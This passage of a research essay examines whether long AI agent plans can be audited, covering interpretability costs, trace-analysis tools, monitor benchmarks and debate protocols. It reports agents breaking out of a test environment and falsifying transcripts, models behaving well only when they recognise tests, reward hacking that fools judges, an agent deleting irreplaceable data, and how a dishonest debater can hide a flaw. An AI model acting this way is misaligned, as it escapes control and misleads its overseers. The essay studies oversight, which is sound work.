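where *z*⁺ is the activation for a position in a preferred line and *z*⁻ is the activation for the matching position in a rejected line. They kept a concept only if another network could learn it from examples and if it was more characteristic of AlphaZero's games than of human ones.

Four leading grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated the concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves in those positions, and tried new positions based on the same concepts. Their scores rose by 6 to 42 percentage points. With only four players and a small number of positions each, luck and practice may account for part of the gain. But the result gives some hope that people can learn judgements that have no short explanation in words, because the grandmasters learned from well-chosen examples. An auditor might likewise learn how an agent judges missing data by studying cases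 it treats as clerical and cases it doesn't.

Board games are a favourable case for interpretability. A Sokoban plan fits on a small grid, and researchers can label each square by watching what the network does next. They can replay a position as often as they like without consequences, and in chess they can use a strong program to check whether a move is good. The hospital plan has no grid on which to label assumptions, and its crucial fact, that laboratory results from one ward never reached the main system, isn't in the model. A game-playing network also keeps its plan in its activations, while a language-model agent spreads its plan across activations, written reasoning, files and messages to sub-agents.

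Even plans for rhymes are harder to recover than plans in Sokoban, as Ma and Rui's mixed results show. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) proposes much simpler techniques than attribution graphs for detecting this kind of planning, and applies them to rhymes and question answering. Simpler tests should make it easier to study more models, but the plans are still only a few words long.

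### One token out of 13 million

An attribution graph explains one token of output for one prompt. Lindsey and colleagues say a trained person can usually understand it in broad terms within one to two hours, not counting follow-up experiments. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's summary of the research, puts the effort at a few hours even for prompts of tens of words.

Explaining all 13 million tokens of the machine-learning research run, at one to two hours per token, would take 6,500 to 13,000 working years. Drawing one graph for each of the lead agent's 554 tool calls would be more sensible and would take 554 to 1,108 hours. A person could read the entire trace in about 650 hours. If graphs worked as often as they did on Anthropic's short prompts, about 140 of the 554 would give satisfying insight, and each would cover one token of a call that contains many.

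Natural language autoencoders save human effort because people can read their output without first labelling features and tracing connections. But Anthropic's version produces about 500 tokens for every activation it explains, so applying it to the whole research run would produce 6.5 billion tokens of explanation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say the method becomes impractical beyond about 10,000 tokens of a single transcript, and the research run is 1,300 times that long.

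Autoencoders are the clearest improvement of 2026, but they don't show that researchers can now fully explain more than a quarter of prompts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using them to generate hypotheses, which researchers then have to test with slower methods such as attribution graphs. According to Henry, the company Goodfire claims in its essay "Neural Networks Are Already Clean" that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Goodfire bases this on what it calls preliminary audits, and its only graph from a model that large is a hand-picked slice. Even an auditor who understood most of the neurons would still need to know how they combined to produce a particular decision.

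*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published by Google DeepMind's interpretability team in December 2025, judged that "most existing interpretability techniques struggle on today's important behaviours". It gave large models, complex environments, agentic behaviour and long chains of thought as examples of the difficulties. The team was explaining why it had changed course after years of ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks. The judgement predates natural language autoencoders, but these are limited to about 10,000 tokens, so it still largely holds for long work.

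### Explaining only the decisive steps

Optimists can reply that nobody needs to explain all 13 million tokens, because most steps in a long plan are routine and an auditor may need the reasons for only a few. Google DeepMind's post describes a case where partial understanding was useful. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had stopped misbehaving in Anthropic's safety tests, apparently because it recognised them as tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with that recognition from the model's activations, it misbehaved about 8% of the time. They found the direction by comparing a single pair of prompts and understood very little else about what the model was doing.

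This reply is right about the number of explanations an auditor needs, but it works best when someone already knows where to look. Suppose an auditor doubts the deletion at step 212, a 30-token command. An autoencoder would write about 15,000 tokens on it, which would take about 45 minutes to read. The auditor could look for claims that recur from token to token and ask a specialist to check the most important one with an attribution graph. A hospital might reasonably pay for this if it couldn't settle the question another way, such as by talking to the ward for five minutes.

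Choosing the steps is the harder problem. Torrielli and colleagues tested this by generating 4.7 million explanations, one for every token in four collections of transcripts. Two collections contained prompt injections, which are pieces of text planted to hijack a model's task. The other two contained transcripts of models that lied or hid a word. The test counted as a success if an explanation mentioned the threat. On three of the four collections, explaining 5% of the tokens kept 95.8% of the success rate from explaining all of them.

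The result is encouraging, but the researchers had told their software what threat to look for. The best way to choose tokens was usually a simple ranking based on the structure of the conversation, such as whether a token belonged to the user's message or the model's reply. The researchers had trained the ranking on transcripts for which they already knew the relevant explanations. It worked partly because the threat appeared in a fixed part of the conversation within each collection, so a similar rule would not lead an auditor to step 212. Selecting 5% of 13 million tokens would also still leave 650,000 explanations.

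Random token sampling often misses evidence that appears in only a few places. In one of Anthropic's safety tests, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens from responses thousands of tokens long. The model's suspicion that it was being tested showed up less often in their readings of those tokens than it did explicitly in the text. Even the tokens next to the written suspicion showed no sign of it. If a belief is readable at 20 of 4,000 tokens, a random sample of 50 would include at least one of them only about 22% of the time. Ranking steps by resampling, as in Du and colleagues' experiments, wouldn't help either, because the deletion barely changed the chance of the final result.

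Some rationales are also spread across several activations. In the couplet, the plan was readable at a single line break, and the researchers could find it because they had only a few dozen tokens to search. The reason for ending a lease in a hospital reorganisation might depend on staffing figures from step 40, a forecast from step 310 and a message from a manager at step 502. The agent may combine these when it decides, or it may have decided in stages, so that no single activation contains the whole argument. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) proposes feeding oracles activations from several layers and tokens at once, which might help them assemble scattered reasons, though an auditor would still have to decide which tokens to include.

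Compaction makes this worse. If the summary at step 500 left out the assumption about the gaps and nothing later restored it, no method can recover it from the activations at step 871. The auditor would have to go back to the session where the assumption was lost, which may be a sub-agent's.

The fourth premise therefore holds for long plans as a whole. Once someone has picked out a particular step, however, white-box methods can sometimes reveal a goal or belief that the written reasoning left out, as they did for the agent that ignored its tool. To use these methods, the hospital needs access to the model's internals. It can examine the activations of an open model, and published autoencoders exist for a few of these, but for a hosted model it must rely on the developer for access.

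Interpretability also requires the developer to keep the model. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Henry reports that outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research spent six days on site and had about 1,300 transcripts. They couldn't run the main model involved, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either. The agents had looked into how to alter their transcripts, and METR found small falsifications in about 7% of those it examined. Activations would have been a useful check on the transcripts, but nobody could compute them any more.

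## Software and language models that read the trace for the auditor

White-box methods can sometimes explain a step, but only after someone has chosen which step to explain. Software and language models seem well suited to choosing among a thousand steps, because they read much faster than people. The fifth premise of the argument that length defeats oversight is that neither automated help nor splitting the plan into parts solves the problem. The evidence on automated help is mixed. Tools make a long trace much easier to navigate, but monitors still miss many decisions an auditor would want to know about, often even though they were given the relevant lines.

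### From a log to a timeline

Transect, the open-source tool behind the figures on the 13-million-token research run, turns a log into a report that a person can navigate. Pilditch and colleagues describe five stages:

1. Ingest. The software numbers the agents' outputs in order, so that everything else in the report can refer to the same turns.
2. Select. The analyst picks which attempt at the task to study. If the analyst doesn't choose, the software takes the earliest attempt that the log marks as successful, which is a poor default for someone looking for failures.
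3. Scan. Programs called scanners go through the trace and extract or label parts of it.
4. Store. The software saves the results in tables.
5. Render. The software builds a timeline in which events and labels link back to the turns they came from.

Some scanners copy only what the log already records, such as compactions, token counts and messages from the operator. Others use a language model, the judge, to label what the agent was doing, using categories the analyst has defined. These labels are the judge's opinion, and even one that sounds factual can mislead. For example, the judge by default labels a sub-agent by its instructions, so a sub-agent told to survey the literature keeps that label even if it spends its whole run debugging.

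For the research run, the judge gave each of the lead agent's 580 outputs one label for its main activity. It labelled 56 outputs "reflecting", two "hypothesising" and none "analysis design". The researchers also looked up references in public registries and couldn't confirm 18 of the 46 in the agent's manuscript, compared with 4 of the 69 in the human paper behind the brief. A missing entry doesn't prove the agent invented a reference, but the unconfirmed references give a reviewer a short list to check by hand.

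### How the analyst's choices affect the finding

Pilditch and colleagues warn that the choice of judge, the rubric (the definitions of the categories) and the unit of analysis can all change what an analyst finds. The unit might be a tool call, a passage of reasoning or a chain of actions. Each choice can seem defensible, yet together they can produce a finding that nobody else can reproduce. For example, because each output got only one label, an output that mostly reported a test but also proposed an idea would not have counted as "hypothesising".

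The judge labelled every output five times and gave the same answer each time for 82% of them. This measures consistency rather than accuracy, since a model that misreads an output once may misread it the same way five times. The judge was Claude Opus 4.7, the same model that had done the research.

Transect's built-in scanner for dividing a run into phases gives the judge an excerpt of at most 300 characters, or about 50 words, from each message, a limit that is easy to overlook. The labels for the research run came from a custom scanner that read the full text. If a long message at step 212 of the hospital plan mentioned the agent's assumption about the gaps, the built-in scanner could leave that sentence out of the excerpt.

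For the hospital plan, Transect would probably show a stretch of data cleaning that included step 212. A statistician who knows that exclusions often cause trouble could go straight to that stretch and read perhaps 50 steps instead of 1,000. A manager might see only a reasonable sequence of phases, much like the flowcharts that misled people in the Microsoft studies. Pilditch and colleagues did not measure whether the timeline saves reviewers time or helps them find more faults.

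Docent, a tool from the research group Transluce, lets a user search a set of traces interactively with a language model's help, whereas Transect applies the same analysis to every run of a given kind. In an older example, Docent revealed that agents attempting InterCode, a test of hacking ability, kept trying to use software packages that weren't installed. Installing them raised GPT-4o's success rate from 68.6% to 78%. A finding like this is easy to trust because anyone can install the packages and rerun the test.

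Both tools leave the final judgement to a person, at least in principle. ICML's *From Scores to Process Evidence*, the abstract of a 2026 keynote on a similar method, treats the boundary between assisting a reviewer and automating the judgement as an open question. A monitor that selects which choices to report to a person is much closer to automation than to assistance.

### Finding the decisions a person should check

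*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests monitors on almost exactly the hospital's problem. One of its motivating examples is an agent that drops incomplete records, which changes the population the analysis represents. Dropping them may be reasonable, but the user should get to decide. The paper's benchmark, AgentMonBench, covers software engineering and has three subsets of 100 examples each.

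| Subset | What the researchers did | What the monitor has to find |
|---|---|---|
| SpecGAP | Deleted a few requirements from each task document, 484 in total, and left the software alone | Important behaviour in the software that the document no longer mentions |
| SilentSwap | Changed five behaviours in each program while all existing tests still passed | Where each change is and what it does |
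| FeedbackTrace | Cut off real coding sessions just before the user objected to something the agent had decided | The decision that the user objected to, and the evidence for it |

SilentSwap shows how much a passing test suite can miss. One illustrative change replaces exact answer matching with a looser check for similar meaning, so the program still runs but its scores mean something different. For every change, the researchers wrote a new test that the original program passed and the altered one failed. They then confirmed that each new test responded only to its own change when all five changes were present.

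Sun and colleagues also propose the Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph to help monitors. Ordinary software builds the graph without calling a language model. It first cuts the trace or code into pieces of evidence, each with an identifier and a location. It then groups the pieces into behaviours. In a trace, a behaviour consists of a demand, the agent's action and its response. Finally, it gathers related behaviours into groups and links the groups. The monitor reads the graph instead of the raw trace or code and makes the judgement itself.

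In code, the links show which functions call which and where data goes. In a trace, they include the order of tasks and any explicit reference from a task to an earlier one. If the hospital agent never mentioned the cleaning after step 212, the graph might have no direct link from the deletion to the result at step 871.

The next table gives one score for each subset, first with the raw material and then with the graph. The SpecGAP score combines precision *P*, the share of the monitor's findings that match a deleted requirement, with recall *R*, the share of deleted requirements it found:

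F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

If a monitor reports ten findings and three of them match three of the five deleted requirements, *P* is 0.3, *R* is 0.6 and F1 is 0.4. A partial match counts as half a match. The SilentSwap score measures how much the lines the monitor cites overlap with the changed lines. The FeedbackTrace score is the share of sessions in which the monitor cited at least one correct piece of evidence.

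| Monitor | SpecGAP | SilentSwap | FeedbackTrace |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.46 → 0.51 | 0.46 → 0.67 | 0.55 → 0.61 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.49 → 0.56 | 0.56 → 0.68 | 0.55 → 0.61 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.48 → 0.53 | 0.56 → 0.71 | 0.51 → 0.57 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.33 → 0.33 | 0.29 → 0.43 | 0.48 → 0.60 |

The graph helps most with locating code changes. Even with the graph, the best monitors cited none of the right evidence in 39 of 100 real sessions. On SpecGAP, Kimi K3 missed or only partly reported 258 of the 484 deleted requirements.

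Better search would fix only some of this. Sun and colleagues examined three monitors' failures and found that the monitor's input had contained all the necessary evidence in every failed FeedbackTrace case and in roughly 70% to 80% of failures on the other two subsets. In these cases, the monitors failed to recognise what the evidence meant. All eight monitors ran with their reasoning switched off or set low, so their scores probably understate what the same models could do. But the prompts also gave them help that a real auditor would not have, by telling them that every SilentSwap program contained exactly five changes and that every FeedbackTrace session contained a decision worth reporting.

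A separate test removed that guarantee by including sessions with nothing to report. With the graph, GLM-5.3 raised an alarm in 54% of the sessions that needed one, up from 46% without it, and in 16% of those that didn't, down from 36%. GPT-5.6 Luna raised an alarm in 94% of the sessions that needed one and 84% of those that didn't, so an auditor would learn very little from its alarms.

The average FeedbackTrace score for three monitors reading raw traces fell from 0.67 in the shortest third of sessions to 0.42 in the longest third. With the graph, the score for the longest third rose to 0.53. Leading models used as monitors generally miss more in longer transcripts. The longest third here had a median of about 86,000 tokens, and the research run generated 150 times as many.

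The most encouraging evidence comes from five small research tasks. Sun and colleagues connected OpenAI's coding agent Codex to the graph and added checklists and prompts that made the agent review its own work. In one task, a classifier got 90 of 120 cases right after training on 80 extra samples, while the baseline got 86. Without the review, Codex delivered the new classifier, but with the review, it traced the extra samples to their source, found that eight were altered copies of the records used for scoring, and kept the baseline. The automated review thus caught the same kind of hidden dependency as in the hospital example. But the researchers ran each task only once with the review and once without, and the checklist told the agent to examine where its data came from.

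### How well models locate errors

*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) was once the standard test of finding errors in agents' traces. It contains 841 errors that people marked in 148 traces of web research and software repair. The best model at the time gave both the right place and the right type of error only 11% of the time. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) later compared GPT-4o, already an old model, with simple guessing on 143 of the traces. GPT-4o never named the exact step that people had marked, while always naming the middle step was right 10% of the time on research tasks and 3% on software tasks.

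Newer models are better, but they still perform poorly on whole traces. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) collected 2,518 runs of up to 200 steps and had people mark the first mistake in each. They then asked six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, to find it. The best accuracy was 26.8% on software tasks and 32.3% on computer use, and accuracy fell as the runs got longer. Two people working separately agreed fairly well on where the first mistake was (0.73, after correcting for chance), so the task wasn't hopelessly ambiguous.

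Some of the damage happened in runs that had passed their final test. One agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of an experiment that had taken weeks.

Rahman and colleagues count a step as a mistake only if it was wrong on the evidence the agent had at the time. The hospital agent knew nothing about the missing laboratory results, so an annotator might well have marked the deletion as correct. A monitor with a perfect score on this benchmark could therefore still fail to flag the deletion. The auditor needs to know about assumptions that would matter if false, as well as about mistakes.

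*TRAJDEBUG* (2026) uses looser scoring and accepts an answer up to three steps before the critical one. Six recent models averaged between 40% and 44%, but only 13% to 23% on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software tasks. *TrajAudit* (2026) found that its method located 54% to 57% of errors in the middle of a run but only 19% to 26% of those in the first fifth. After an early error, all the later steps build on it, so the trace has no visible change from good work to bad. When the method was wrong, it usually chose a step after the error. The hospital's deletion comes 21% of the way through, and the steps after it look consistent.

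Three results suggest that better methods can do much more. In the first, from the company Deepchecks, Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026, *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*) had GPT-5.4 judge TRAIL's traces one piece at a time instead of all at once, and added separate checks on the run as a whole. The share of flagged places that contained an error rose from 29% to 82% on web research and from 7% to 86% on software. Reading everything at once had also failed outright on 23% of the software traces because they didn't fit in the model's context.

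These percentages cover only what the monitor flagged, so a monitor that reported one obvious error and missed ten others would score 100%. Another of the paper's scores penalises misses, but it checks only the type of error, not its location. It rose less, from 0.43 to 0.55 on web research and from 0.50 to 0.70 on software. Judging pieces separately is also least likely to help with a fault like the hospital's, because the deletion looks fine by itself. The checks on the whole run look for patterns such as repeated calls or an unfinished task, and the hospital agent's run had no such pattern.

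The other two results come from training. Rahman and colleagues trained a small model called Scout on their annotated runs, and it located first mistakes better than all six large models. It also worked on scientific tasks, although its training had covered only coding and computer use. *RecordRoute* (2026), which learned from labelled failures, did better still and identified the exact step in 90.9% of cases across its tests.

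If that accuracy carried over to plans of 1,000 steps, the fifth premise would be hard to defend for runs known to have failed. An engineer with a broken program could find the cause in minutes. But the hospital study ends with a plausible result and a tidy report, so an auditor may not know whether the run failed. Deciding whether anything went wrong is a different task, and Rahman and colleagues found that every large model they tested was biased toward either flagging good runs or missing bad ones.

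### Judging research and deciding how hard to look

Whether the hospital agent should have dropped the records is partly a question of good research practice, and models have done poorly on such questions. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. The best model agreed with experts on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for human experts. Sarah Wang reran the test in November with newer models, which scored near or below chance. Choosing between proposals is harder than spotting a doubtful exclusion, but both depend on knowing what a good researcher would worry about.

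A monitor also has to check the evidence before it can judge. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) ran 540 sessions in which AI models wrote or reviewed short financial briefs. Each brief gave nine figures taken from company filings, and some contained one planted error. The reviewer, a Claude Sonnet model, could look up the true figures one at a time. Its prompt set a penalty of 3 minutes for each lookup and 600 minutes for each error that got through.

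Checking all nine figures therefore took 27 minutes. If a fraction *q* of briefs contained an error, checking nothing lost 600*q* minutes on average, so a full check was worthwhile when *q* was above 27/600, or 4.5%. In 96% of 120 reviews where the prompt stated the true error rate, the reviewer checked either everything or nothing. It switched from nothing to everything between error rates of 2% and 5%, which was sensible given the 4.5% threshold. But it rarely checked only some of the figures, even though a single lookup caught about a third of the planted errors.

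All-or-nothing checking is tolerable when there are nine figures to check. A full check of a 1,000-step plan may take too many resources, and if the monitor then checks nothing, it is useless to the auditor.

The reviewer was also easy to mislead about how much checking it needed to do. When Lijo told it that 3% of briefs contained errors, but the true rate was 30%, 29 of 40 reviews looked up nothing, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of briefs. When it was told the true rate, none got through. Instructing it to treat the stated record as unverified barely helped. Every review that looked up a figure exposing the error corrected it, so all the failures came from not looking. A hospital that told its monitor how reliable the agent usually was could get the same result. The experiment covers only one model, with explicit costs in its prompt, so other monitors may divide their effort differently.

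### Who checks the monitor

An auditor who can't read a trace and relies on a monitor's account of it needs a reason to trust that account. A second monitor could check the first, but then the auditor needs a reason to trust the second. In debate, the two models argue with each other, but a person still has to decide which one is right. Pilditch and colleagues acknowledge that their own tools could end up replacing unread transcripts with claims that nobody can verify.

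The best reply is that a claim with a link to its source is much cheaper to check than the trace. Suppose a monitor makes 300 claims about the research run, each with a link. At two minutes a claim, checking them all would take ten hours, compared with 650 hours to read the trace. The auditor could also check a random sample. Lijo gives the standard rule that after *k* independent checks with no errors, one can be 95% confident that the error rate is below

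1 − 0.05^(1/*k*)

For *k* = 59, this is just under 5%. The auditor could therefore establish in two hours that at least 95% of that monitor's claims are accurate. The regress stops there because the final check is a person reading the log.

This works well for claims about particular events. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that deletes a database. Deletions are rare, so a person can easily check each one a monitor reports. If a monitor reported to the hospital that step 212 removed 200 patients and that the result at step 871 uses only the rest, a reviewer could confirm both facts in a few minutes and then call the ward.

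A link is weaker support when the lines it leads to are misleading. In another of the Codex tasks, the agent reported that its checks of an outside service had all passed. The log recorded four passes, but those checks had reused a stored response without contacting the service. A reviewer who followed a link to the four passes would have found them accurately recorded and wrongly concluded that the agent had tested the service.

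Claims that something did *not* happen are even harder to check. No line of the log shows that "no other step changed which patients were in the study", so an auditor might have to read the whole log to check it. The finding that the research agent hardly ever formed hypotheses is also a claim of this kind, so Pilditch and colleagues treat it as weak evidence.

The reply fails for omissions, because the sample of 59 claims measures only how often the monitor is wrong in what it reports. A monitor could describe steps 190 to 240 of the hospital plan as "reconciled formats and cleaned the data", with correct links, and never mention the excluded patients. The auditor could check every claim, find them all true and sign a false report. This is why Kirgis and colleagues advise people looking for rare, serious incidents to focus on reducing misses. But to estimate how often a monitor misses things,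 an auditor needs traces with known faults. AgentMonBench provides these for software, and its results are a reason to expect many omissions.

Ordinary software can sometimes rule out an omission. A scanner could list every command in the hospital plan that left the patient table with fewer rows. If the log contains all the commands and table sizes, the list will be complete and will include the drop from 2,000 to 1,800, even if the agent judged it harmless. But logs may be incomplete. The scanner that traced shared files in the research run missed some shell commands and direct messages between agents. Someone also has to decide in advance that shrinking tables matter. That is easier than foreseeing the particular error, since a statistician would want the list for almost any study, but finding a fault that leaves the number of rows unchanged would require a different list.

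## Splitting a long plan into parts a person can judge

An auditor who can't judge 1,000 steps may still be able to judge the one that matters, if they have a reliable way to find it. A list of commands that shrank a table is one way to find it, but only for one kind of fault. In a more general method, two AI models argue about the plan until their disagreement is small enough for a person to settle. If this method works, the fifth premise is wrong, because splitting a plan into parts does close the gap.

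### How debate narrows a dispute

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a zero-sum game in which two models answer a question and take turns making short statements. A human judge then picks the model that gave the most true and useful information. In the paper's example, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The judge has to settle one fact about passports, whereas a full comparison would cover the weather, the beaches and much else.

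The proposal assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If so, a model trained on this game should learn to tell the truth. Irving and colleagues meant debate mainly as a training method, but an auditor could also use it on a finished plan, with Alice defending the plan and Bob attacking it.

Debate can handle a long plan because the debaters can keep halving the part in dispute. Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about the result of a calculation with 1,000 steps. Alice states the intermediate result after step 500. If Bob rejects it, they argue about the first half, and if he accepts it, they argue about the second. Alice then states the result at the midpoint of the disputed half, and they repeat this until a single step is left. This takes at most ten rounds for 1,000 steps, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024, and at most twenty for a million.

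Suppose Bob thinks the hospital plan went wrong at step 212, where the agent deleted the incomplete records. Each round cuts the disputed stretch by about half, from the whole plan to steps 1–500, then 1–250, until after ten rounds only step 212 is left. Alice then has to defend the claim that removing 200 records kept the comparison fair. Bob replies that the incomplete records in the treated group belong to patients who reacted badly and changed wards, and the judge phones the ward to check.

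The phone call matters because, as Irving and colleagues point out, nobody can usefully debate how a coin landed if the coin is never revealed. The wording of the claim also matters, because step 212 would pass if Alice had to show only that the delete command ran as written.

### Tests with real judges

Recent experiments give some support to debate, although they used short arguments. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people. The participants chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single model argued for one answer, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change small enough to be due to chance.

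The improvement is real but modest, since guessing would score 50%. Combining several people's answers, with votes weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Debate helped AI judges less consistently. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not statistically significant. A hospital that replaced its human judge with a cheaper model could therefore lose the benefit.

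Debate also seems to help in training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge (*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, 2026). When the judge saw only the solutions, the model learned to fool it, and accuracy fell while reward rose. When a critic argued against each solution, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 72.6% without the critic, 74.7% with it, and 77.3% when the model was trained on the correct answers. Debate therefore closed 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on correct answers.

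The critic could write at most 150 words. Without this limit, it won almost every debate because the judge favoured long criticisms. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the limit can also stop a critic from explaining a real flaw properly, which would be a serious handicap in a dispute about missing clinical data. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four oversight games in which debate did best, but success in all four fell as the overseen model grew stronger.

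### When neither debater can find the flaw

Halving a plan works only if Bob knows which half to reject. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that in debates between people about physics problems, a dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate, even when both debaters knew the conclusion was wrong. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

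They illustrate it with a very large number that is the product of two unknown primes. A quick test proves that the number isn't prime, but it doesn't reveal the factors, and nobody knows a practical way to find them. Suppose Alice claims that the number is prime. She divides the possible factors up to its square root into 1,024 ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. She is right about all but one. Bob knows from the quick test that one of these claims is false, but he can't tell which. If he guesses in each of ten rounds, he has a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching the false claim and will otherwise end up disputing a range that Alice is right about.

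A judge might learn to distrust this particular argument, because searching for factors is so much harder than running the test. Barnes and Christiano were more worried by the physics arguments, which they couldn't distinguish from honest ones. They also give a general recipe. To defend a false conclusion *F*, Alice picks a statement *A* that is about as likely to be true as false, and makes two claims:

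1. *A*
2. If *A*, then *F*

Exactly one of the two claims is false, the second if *A* is true and the first if *A* is false. A debater who can't find out whether *A* is true can't say which claim is false.

In the hospital example, Alice could defend the treatment by claiming that the two groups were equally sick at the start, and that if they were, the treatment lowers readmissions. Suppose Bob knows from several large trials that the treatment has no effect, but has no data on how sick these patients were. He knows that one of Alice's claims is false but can't identify which. Alice can then split each claim in the same way. After ten rounds, she has 1,024 claims, and only one is false.

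The judge can't simply reject long arguments whose flaws nobody can find, because a correct plan may look the same, and an opponent can say that it too probably contains a mistake. Random checks help little, because any step the judge checks will be right in the honest argument and almost always right in the dishonest one. If one step out of 1,000 is bad, the sample of 59 that was enough for checking a monitor's claims would include it only 5.9% of the time. The judge would have to check 950 steps for a 95% chance of finding it.

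### Betting on where the flaw is

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change the game so that Bob doesn't have to find the flaw. Each round has three stages:

1. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into a few subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each subclaim is true.
3. Alice picks one subclaim to examine further and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low.

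They repeat the process with the chosen subclaim until they reach one simple enough for a person to judge. Alice gains points in proportion to the size of Bob's error when she is right about its direction, and loses points when she is wrong. Later rounds are worth more, so Bob can't gain by doubting true claims early and correcting himself at the end.

Suppose one of Alice's ten subclaims is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice will probably pick a true one, for which Bob's estimate is only 10 percentage points too low. She gains little because she can't show that his doubts are unreasonable, whereas in the original game Bob would have lost because he couldn't find the flaw.

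The difficulty is that Bob can also spread small doubts over a correct argument. If he gives each of 1,000 essential steps a 99.9% chance of being right, independently, the whole plan has only a 37% chance. An honest Alice therefore needs an argument that can survive small doubts, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues call stable. If each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, a ρ-stable argument satisfies

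P(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρ × ε

An argument with a small ρ is robust to errors. Suppose we conclude that a drug works if most studies support it, and two thirds of them do. Overturning that conclusion would require a quarter of the supportive studies (a sixth of all the studies) to be wrong, so ρ is 4. If a conclusion instead needs every one of *q* steps to be right, ρ is *q*, because an error in any one step is enough to overturn it.

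Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that in a debate with *d* levels of splitting, an honest Alice who has a stable argument and can answer her own subclaims earns at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1) on average, whatever Bob does. They also prove that for any Alice, there is a Bob with comparable computing power who keeps her average reward close to that figure multiplied by the share of questions she answers correctly. Lying therefore reduces her reward. Guarding against obfuscation also means that an honest Alice whose only argument is fragile may lose.

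The proof constructs a suitable Bob from the correct answers, which nobody has when debate is needed. It therefore shows that such a Bob exists, but not that training would produce him. Bob's computation also grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in each round, and the guarantee is an average over many questions, so it may fail for a particular plan. The paper's first version defined stability incorrectly, which made its main theorem incorrect. The definition above comes from the corrected version of July 2026.

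### Why ten rounds may not be enough

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler game with a guarantee for each individual question. Its example, an AI agent carrying out a social science project, is close to the hospital's problem. Alice again splits her claim and says which subclaims are true. Bob can win at once by showing that her argument is too sensitive to small errors. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities he calculates from the structure of the argument, so he doesn't need to know which subclaim is false. If Alice's original claim is false, he has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false subclaim in each round, and so at least a 1/ρ^*d* chance of exposing her by the end of *d* rounds.

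How useful this is depends on the argument. Suppose a claim rests on the majority of 99 papers, each paper rests on the majority of 99 pieces of evidence, and Alice says that two thirds support her at both levels. There are 9,801 pieces of evidence, but one debate has at least a 1 in 16 chance of catching a lie. After 47 debates, in which the person judges 47 items, the chance is above 95%.

A plan in which every step must be right is much harder to judge. Each halving produces a claim that needs both halves, so ρ is 2, and ten rounds give Bob a 1 in 1,024 chance. He would need over 3,000 debates to reach 95%, which is more work than checking every step. Li and colleagues also prove that a cleverer game can't avoid most of this work. If people can only answer questions one at a time, without revealing how they reach their answers, any method that is right 90% of the time needs at least 820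 judgments for a plan of 1,024 steps.

The ten-round figure is therefore correct, but only for a debater who already knows where the fault is. Halving gives almost no help to a debater who knows only that there is a fault somewhere.

The hospital could ask its agent for a more robust argument. The agent might analyse the data in several ways, such as keeping all the patients, estimating the missing values or comparing each ward separately, and claim an effect only if most of the results clearly agreed. But this won't work for some plans. The hospital can end a lease only once, so it can't try several ways of doing it and compare the outcomes.

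### Training models to write checkable solutions

Developers can also train a model to make each part easier to judge. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first found that training a model from the GPT-4 family only to get school mathematics problems right made its solutions harder for people to check. The model started solving each problem in several ways, and later its text became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still correct. People given 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at judging them.

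The researchers then trained the model, called the prover, against a much smaller verifier. In each round, the verifier learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the prover then trained in two roles. In the helpful role it earned reward for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in the sneaky role for incorrect ones that convinced it. The next verifier trained on the sneaky solutions, which made it harder to fool.

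Over the rounds, people became better and faster at judging the helpful solutions, even though the training used only a small model as the reader. By the end, the solutions were as legible as those from before training, and far more of them were correct. But they were still less accurate than those of the model trained only for correctness (60% compared with 80%, according to Kim and Lee's 2026 paper *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*). Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy the "legibility tax".

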